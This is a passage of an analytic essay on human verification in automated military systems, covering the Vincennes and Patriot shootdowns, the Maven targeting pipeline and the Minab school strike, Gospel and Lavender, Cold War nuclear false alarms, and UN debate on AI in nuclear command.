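Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed the airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They had reason to fear a descending fighter, because they were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had also hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

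The Patriot operators accepted a wrong label from their system, whereas the crew of the Vincennes held a belief that their own system contradicted. Human judgement had failed on the Vincennes, so adding more of it would not have helped unless a second person had checked the altitude data independently instead of relying on what colleagues were saying.

Display design can make such a check easier. If a console shows altitude only as a number, an operator who reads 9,000 feet, turns to something else and then reads 11,000 feet has to remember the first figure to know that the aircraft is climbing. Under stress, he may remember it wrongly or read the number for another track. An upward arrow, or a short line showing the last minute's altitude, would let him see the climb without remembering the earlier figure. He might still fail to look at the display, but he would have less to work out when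 frightened.

People can also misidentify an aircraft they see directly. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. Newdick explains that external fuel tanks made the Black Hawks look more like Hinds. The crew of a nearby radar aircraft knew that friendly helicopters were in the area but did not tell the pilots. The fighter that the airfield battery sends to identify an aircraft is a valuable separate check, but its pilot also needs to know which friendly aircraft are nearby.

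The Navy studied training for more than ten years after the Vincennes incident. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the Navy concluded that good decisions depend mainly on understanding the situation, which requires deep technical and tactical knowledge. It also concluded that crews must train as teams and practise adapting to ambiguous cases. The Army's inquiry identified similar gaps in Patriot training after 2003.

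### Recent campaigns

Long experience with Aegis did not prevent another mistaken shootdown. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18F returning to its carrier for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Gettysburg almost shot down a second F/A-18 during the same operation. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy, in an investigation published a year later, blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The ship's force had been defending itself against real drones and missiles, so the cruiser's crew had good reason to expect another attack.

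A larger loss followed in March 2026, early in the war with Iran, when friendly fire destroyed three U.S. F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses. On the day of the incident, Newdick wrote that it looked eerily similar to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and U.S. Central Command initially blamed Kuwaiti air defences.

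A preliminary investigation found that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the American aircraft while Iranian drones and missiles were approaching, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not independently verify this. If this account is correct, a pilot shot down the aircraft, not a ground battery firing automatically. The incident would then be evidence about identification and coordination between allies, but would provide little evidence about Patriot's modes.

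The U.S. military has also investigated whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 near Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*. The pilot ejected, and rescuers recovered him in good condition. As the Kuwait case shows, investigators may end up rejecting the first explanation.

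## Targeting: many components working at high volume

Unlike an air-defence crew, which reacts to whatever flies towards it, a targeting staff searches for things to attack. It often has days to check each one, but it may have thousands to check. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets. They used the Maven Smart System, which connects databases, image classifiers, language models and ranking algorithms to the people who order strikes.

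The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over the work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system in detail but relies partly on Palantir's documents and demonstrations. It is therefore better evidence of what the software can do than of how staffs use it in a war.

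### One launcher, from video to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. The launcher is invented, but the steps follow public descriptions of Maven.

Maven first combines the video with other data about the area. In 2024, U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, which can include radar, intercepted signals and documents. Engineers and database managers make the important decisions for this step in advance by choosing which sources to connect and how often to update them. People at later steps can check the launcher only against the sources that were connected.

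An image classifier then screens the video for anything that deserves attention. It labels the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst can check the boxed object but will probably never see anything the classifier missed. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts.

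The analyst decides whether the label is right. He can compare the video with a radar image or an older photograph, and he may know that the enemy builds decoys from wood and sheet metal. If he accepts the label, officers later in the process can still ask why, but they would have to go back to the video to repeat his check.

An officer can now query a language model about the launcher. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help develop courses of action. The output might show, for example, that three launchers have used this warehouse in a month. The officer can then call up the three detections and check them himself.

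Accounts differ on how much more the language model does. Air Force Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. (The contract dispute described earlier put Claude's place in the system in doubt.) A military lawyer can check a drafted justification against the evidence, but if both come from the same database entry, they will match even when the entry is wrong.

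Next, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft, missiles and artillery that could hit the launcher, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Like the optimiser that matched interceptors to threats, it does not check whether the target was identified correctly. If the "launcher" is really a mobile crane, the algorithm will still recommend an efficient way to destroy it. The officer can reject its first choice, perhaps because the warhead would also bring down the warehouse.

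A person then orders the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says people previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems. The manual process was slow, and copying data between systems causes mistakes, but it probably also put each target in front of more people, any of whom might have noticed something odd. Whoever gives the order can still refuse, wait or ask for a newer picture, but there may be no further check once the weapon is on its way.

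Finally, the staff uses drone and satellite imagery to assess the damage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Maven can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. This is the feedback that SAGE's engineers wanted, but its usefulness depends on what the assessment measures. If the staff checks only whether the weapon destroyed the object in the yellow box, it will count a strike on a misidentified crane as a success, and the classifier may misidentify the next crane too.

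### What the performance figures measure

The best-known claim for Maven is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller cell did this in 2023 and 2024 during Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the claim to a 2024 study by its own researcher Emelia Probasco. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Admiral Whitworth, who ran the agency that develops Maven's image classifiers, said that the small team had done better than the large one.

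The comparison is between an exercise and a real war. Sensors, networks and weapons also improved over the 20 years between them, so Maven does not account for the whole difference. The 20 people do not appear to include the engineers who maintained the software or the analysts elsewhere who supplied its data. The published claim covers speed and staffing but includes no count of wrong targets for either cell.

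Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20 that handled the same number of targets, with software gathering all the data, would have a third as much time to analyse each one. This estimate is rough because Cukor was speaking loosely, but it suggests that automated data gathering can explain most of the reduction in staff, though perhaps not all of it.

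The figure of 1,000 targets in a day also measures quantity. CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. But the number of strikes depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range as well as on software, and it includes any strikes on the wrong place. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian sites.

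Maven was less accurate than human analysts in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, gives the same figure for desert terrain, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It is unclear how many images the tests used or how they counted missed objects. The figures are at least two years old, and CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since 2024.

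These figures describe the classifier's labels before anyone has checked them, so they do not mean that 40 or 70 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target. Suppose 60 of every 100 labels are right, and an analyst correctly judges 84 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones. He accepts about 50 right labels and 6 wrong ones, so 89 per cent of the labels he passes on are right. If only 30 of every 100 labels are right, he accepts about 25 right ones and 11 wrong ones, and the share falls to 69 per cent. If he accepts all of those labels without checking them, only 30 per cent of the labels he passes on are right.

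Analysts can adjust to bad conditions if the software warns them, but a model may report high confidence even when it is wrong. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that the program was "confidently wrong" because its developers had given it the wrong training data.

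### Minutes for each target

How carefully people can check each target depends on how many people are checking. Twenty people on duty around the clock provide 480 working hours a day. Maven could reportedly process 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, which would allow about 29 minutes of staff time per target. Its reported capacity with language models is 5,000 a day, which would allow less than 6 minutes.

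The military has not published its staffing, so the table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. The first column uses about 342 targets a day, the average for the first 38 days against Iran.

| Reviewers (illustrative) | 342 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people in all, each working 12 hours | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 on duty around the clock | 84 minutes | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
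| 100 on duty around the clock | 7 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

Keeping 20 people on duty all day takes about 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The calculation also assumes that reviewers do nothing else and that one person checks each target. If two people check each target separately, each reviewer has half as much time per target.

On the other hand, 5,000 is a processing capacity, and the force struck far fewer targets on an average day. Staff can also discard many candidates quickly and spend the time on the rest. The greater danger is a sudden peak in volume. Whitworth said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Twenty people dividing those decisions among themselves would have 72 seconds for each.

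The sum doesn't apply well to targets that a staff prepared before a war. A naval base, for example, doesn't move, so analysts can study it months in advance. The strike that has drawn the most criticism of Maven was on a target of this kind.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, U.S. missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while it was in session. Counts of the dead differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News investigation that found at least 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026) lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

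The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Bloomberg reconstructed what went wrong from interviews with more than two dozen current and former U.S. officials, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises its findings. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Some U.S. analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In February 2026 that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

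NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so the reported age may be approximate, or the image may have been too poor to show them. Other evidence of the school was easy to find. Air Force Times notes that it had a website and was active on social media.

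The database entry was a shared cause of error, so only a source outside the database could have exposed the mistake. Checking targets against recent images would not have taken long. If each of the first day's 1,000 targets took ten minutes, 20 analysts could have finished in a little over eight hours. They might still have missed some errors, but officials involved in the inquiry agreed that the new construction at Minab was clearly visible. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's urgency had left less time to settle the target list. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished this urgency from the haste of active combat, because the United States chose when to begin.

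The Pentagon had also lost most of the people likely to ask about a school. According to NDTV, Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the error.

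### What AI contributed to the strike

No published evidence shows that a model misidentified the school. The misclassification predated the software's role in the campaign, and people had failed to correct it. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and pointed to human error. Former military officials quoted in Air Force Times blamed people for supplying the system with outdated data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

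Maven may still have passed the error on. NDTV reports that the site was entered into the system with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Klare, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, says that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. If the data identified the site as a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz, an algorithm could well have ranked it highly, since Iran's navy was a priority.

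The software may also have made people less careful. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they showed automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the entry was sound. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, the company has reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

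A function that flags stale database entries would be useful if it could consult sources outside the main database. If it compared an entry only with documents derived from that entry, it would find no inconsistency. Staffs would also need to know what share of stale entries it catches. If it catches 80 per cent and staffs stop doing their own checks because they have it, they could miss more errors than before.

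A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a partly different account in September, according to the Reuters story *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* in The Straits Times. The mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It concluded that U.S. forces had been reckless, not merely negligent, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Both accounts could be right, because a false report of a commander's presence would seem more believable at a place the database already listed as a base.

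The U.S. government has not published its findings. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to several news organisations. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times) reported in mid-October that the full investigation had been all but complete for months. It had reportedly identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon spokesman said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. Until the report appears, the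 account of AI's role rests mainly on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to shift blame to the software or away from it.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two comparable systems in Gaza after October 2023. The Gospel proposes mainly buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender identifies people.

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Most other details come from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. According to their accounts, which Airwars repeats, Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas, and officers compared the Gospel to a "mass assassination factory". One source said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

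The Israeli military disputed this description in April 2024. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Neither the rules nor one officer's account is enough to establish what most officers did. Both sides agree that analysts used a computer system called Lavender, but outsiders cannot establish how many of its identifications were wrong or how many led to strikes.

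At 20 seconds per name, 20 people could review all 37,000 names in a little over ten hours. At 29 minutes per name, they would need 37 days of round-the-clock work. Even the longer review might be weak. An analyst can learn from a new photograph that a building is a school, but not whether a man belongs to Hamas. For that he needs other intelligence about the man, and if Lavender has already used all of it, he has nothing left to check the answer against.

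### Ukraine and China

Ukrainian forces received a basic version of Maven in 2022 to help find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. According to Airwars, the results were mixed because snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered the system. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it more suitable for massive offensives against targets in the open. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker interviewed for the article said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. These developers' statements about their own products don't show how operators decide under fire.

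Much less is public about Chinese systems. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a command network would use large data sets and artificial intelligence to find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them. The concept shows what Chinese planners want but gives little evidence of how well any system in service works or how much officers question it.

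### Whether speed has weakened verification

Commanders say it has not. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support this. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, says a commander will always be the one held responsible, whatever the software did.

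Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but they doubt that the approval accomplishes much. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that approval could become a formality. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional human-rights commission in September that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes and that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control".

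Both positions can be true, since Cooper was describing who decides and his critics were asking whether that person has the time and evidence to decide well. The targeter often accepted the suggestions, but that proves little by itself because they may have been good. The more worrying part of Manson's account is that the targeter could not see the reasons for them.

Faster software could in principle improve verification. By Cukor's proportions, an analyst who spends 100 minutes on a target spends 97 gathering data and 3 analysing it. If software cut the gathering to 2 minutes, he could handle five times as many targets and still spend 18 minutes analysing each, instead of 3. If his commander wanted 20 times as many, he would be back to 3 minutes. Whether the software improves verification therefore depends on how many targets the commander demands.

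No public record shows which choice commanders made in Iran. They could show which one they made by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target, how often they rejected one, and how many rejections and approvals later proved wrong. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged the commission to consider whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Such an audit may be impossible for some past strikes. In February 2024, U.S. forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped find them. One strike that night killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson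 then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was one of the 85.

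## Nuclear warning: decisions that cannot be tested or reversed

A government that launches nuclear missiles because of a false warning cannot recall them, whereas a targeting staff can learn from a mistaken strike before it plans the next one. Nobody can stage a real attack to test the warning system, so most of the evidence about how well it works comes from false alarms. Official records describe the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in detail.

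### From the sensors to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a U.S. Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the U.S. warning system worked at the time. Infrared satellites watched for the heat of rocket motors, and radars on the ground then looked for the missiles. Computers at NORAD, the U.S.–Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, combined the data. They sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve command centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

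Duty officers at the four posts then judged the warning in up to three telephone conferences. The first included only the duty officers. The second brought in senior commanders and started precautions, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. The third included the president, who alone could order a nuclear attack.

From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences at the first level and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second level and none reached the third. Of the four, one began with a Soviet training launch, one with an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and two with false data from NORAD's computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports a fifth alarm at the second level, on 6 June 1980, but the Senate report does not list it.

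All this had to happen quickly, because Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive and missiles from submarines could have taken less. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an estimate that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The pressure grew when the Carter and Reagan administrations added options to U.S. war plans for launching on warning or under attack (National Security Archive, 2019).

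The system looked for each missile in two physically different ways, which engineers call dual phenomenology. A satellite detects heat, so other hot or bright things on the ground or in the atmosphere can set off a false detection. A radar detects echoes, and in 1960 one in Greenland reported an attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Two satellites of the same type could easily both mistake sunlight on the same cloud for a missile. A satellite and a radar seldom make the same mistake at once, because sunlight on a cloud does not return a missile's radar echo and the moon does not look like a burning rocket motor.

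This protects only against errors that begin in the sensors. A fault in the computers that combine the data can still display a convincing false attack. The Americans had a second safeguard, because the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a country expects one attack in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Each of its sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. The table lists the alarms expected in a million days and applies Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculations for aircraft.

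| What raises the alarm (hypothetical) | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors together | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors together, with a shared fault that triggers both once in 100,000 days | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |
| The same two, plus a third sensor that the fault cannot reach | 0.97 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

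The shared fault occurs only once in 274 years, but it causes nearly all the false alarms from the pair. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same fault would leave the chance at about 9 per cent.

In a crisis, an attack might become a thousand times more likely. A single sensor's alarm would then be right 91 per cent of the time, although the officers would see the same thing on their screens. Nobody can measure how likely an attack is before the alarm, so a frightened government could easily overestimate it. Launching on a 99 per cent chance of attack would still carry a one per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike therefore has a strong reason to wait.

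These rates are also almost impossible to verify. By the earlier rule for trials without failures, testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to show that a sensor gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days. To support the 99 per cent detection rate, they would need about 300 attacks, all of them detected. Test launches show whether a satellite can detect a few rockets, but not how the whole system would perform with hundreds at once.

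The real system gave false alarms much more often than the hypothetical one. In 1979 and early 1980, an alarm reached the second level about once every 137 days. If the rate of attack was one in a million days, such an alarm had about a 1 in 7,300 chance of being real.

### A test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The attack was simulated, and output from test software running on NORAD's computers had reached the live warning display for reasons nobody could explain. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, wrote after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused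 it.

Direct sensor data exposed the error. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A second-level conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

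The Air Force afterwards spent $16 million on a separate test centre, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

### The faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, the equipment that prepared them had a chip, costing less than 50 cents, that began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

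False missiles first appeared on 28 May, at two command posts, for about six seconds. Early on 3 June, SAC's screen showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen later showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen began to show an attack too. At one point it listed 220 missiles as having already landed.

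NORAD's own screens showed no attack throughout, because the data they displayed did not pass through the faulty equipment. Its officers could accurately report this, but they had no way to see what their computers were sending to everyone else.

Officers recognised the mistake because the sensors had sent no warning, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the screens differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts reached this conclusion within minutes. Yet the second-level conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and by then the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off.

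Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, asks why a false alarm took so long to resolve. In his reconstruction, NORAD had already reported twice that there was no attack when the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to the second level. The Senate report says the officer did this to end the incident and make clear to everyone that there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous and thinks the officers were following their checklists, which had no entry for a display they did not trust.

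NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June they again reported missiles that did not exist. The software that engineers had installed to catch these false reports did not work. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert, although the duty officers' conference lasted only about two minutes.

The remedies were fairly simple. NORAD gave the line-check message a different format and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper, adds that SAC would no longer alert its bombers based on the display alone, but would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct data from the sensors supported it.

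Brown and the two senators concluded that the human safeguards had worked. They had, in that no nuclear-armed aircraft took off in either year, but both alarms came when few people expected an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have gone further during a serious political crisis or if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger, asking whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

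Even the best-known story from these years has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Podvig links it to 3 June 1980, when an alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

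### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the early-warning bunker south of Moscow, at a time of high tension over new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds resembled rocket exhaust to the satellites' sensors, and the software classified the signal as a launch. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the system, called Oko, had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

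Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the number on his screen. He also distrusted the software, which he knew unusually well because adjusting it was his main job. Physics Today notes that ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Petrov had therefore caught the error before readings from a sensor that worked on a different principle supported his judgment. The episode lasted minutes, but no published Soviet document appears to give a timeline as detailed as Brown's.

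Petrov showed courage and made the right call, but nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had confirmed the alarm, so the common claim that he saved the world is uncertain. He could not launch anything, and the computer had already passed its alarm up the chain of command. Several levels of officers stood between him and the political leaders, and any of them might have asked why radar had detected nothing. Soviet forces also seem to have planned at that time to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. However, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair expected that leaders who heard of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

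### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give orders, so during the 1980s they developed a system called Perimeter. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. It could operate if certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and no contact with the political or military leadership. A few officers deep in a bunker could then launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

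In this description, machines check the conditions and pass on the order, while the crew makes the last human decision. This is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale used earlier, at which the machine acts only if a person approves. The crew's approval might be a weak check, because they would be cut off from everyone who could tell them more, and their instructions might leave them little to decide.

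Perimeter could make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could meet two of its conditions at once by setting off the blast sensors and cutting the links to the leadership.

Accounts differ on whether leaders had to activate the system in advance, how much freedom the crew had to refuse, and whether it still operates. The National Security Archive says only that it may have been in service as late as the early 1990s, and that its history will remain unclear until Russia releases documents. Blair was uneasy that the system gave so few people control of launch orders and automated so much around them.

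### Whether to admit AI

Few officials propose letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. The current dispute is about using AI for warning and planning, where supporters cite the amount of data and the shortage of time. In the first half of 1980, duty officers held about a dozen conferences a day, nearly all about harmless events. A model that recognised a falling rocket body sooner would leave more of the few available minutes for judgement. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions itself.

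Opponents can reply that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the model on simulated ones. The model might then learn patterns peculiar to the simulator, as the image classifier learned to look for concrete pads. Podvig worries about how people would respond to the model. In 1980 officers took a screen of random numbers seriously for half an hour while the sensors showed nothing. He thinks an assessment from a sophisticated AI program would be harder to dismiss, and that a call to NORAD might not help if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its assessment.

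If one model reads both the satellite and the radar data and gives the officers a single answer, a fault in the model can defeat both sensors at once. The risk is much smaller if the officers can also see each sensor's data directly. The wargames described earlier are a reason for caution about using language models in planning, since the models often changed their advice on escalation when researchers repeated the question.

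Governments have made only limited commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to extend this commitment beyond launch to warning. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without addressing warning or planning. Russia did not join either statement, and neither is a treaty.

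In 2025, Mexico and other countries proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution expresses concern that technical faults in AI could lead to accidental nuclear use, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The text, reprinted in part in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence". The wording therefore allows for AI in some systems. Like most Assembly resolutions,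 it is not legally binding.

In the committee, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained. Three of the opponents had promised human control in 2022, so a vote against the resolution is not necessarily a vote against human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with a wider resistance to international rules. Speaking about a companion resolution on military AI, the U.S. delegation had warned against "a global governance regime" for the technology. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the nuclear resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry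 and uneven commitments.

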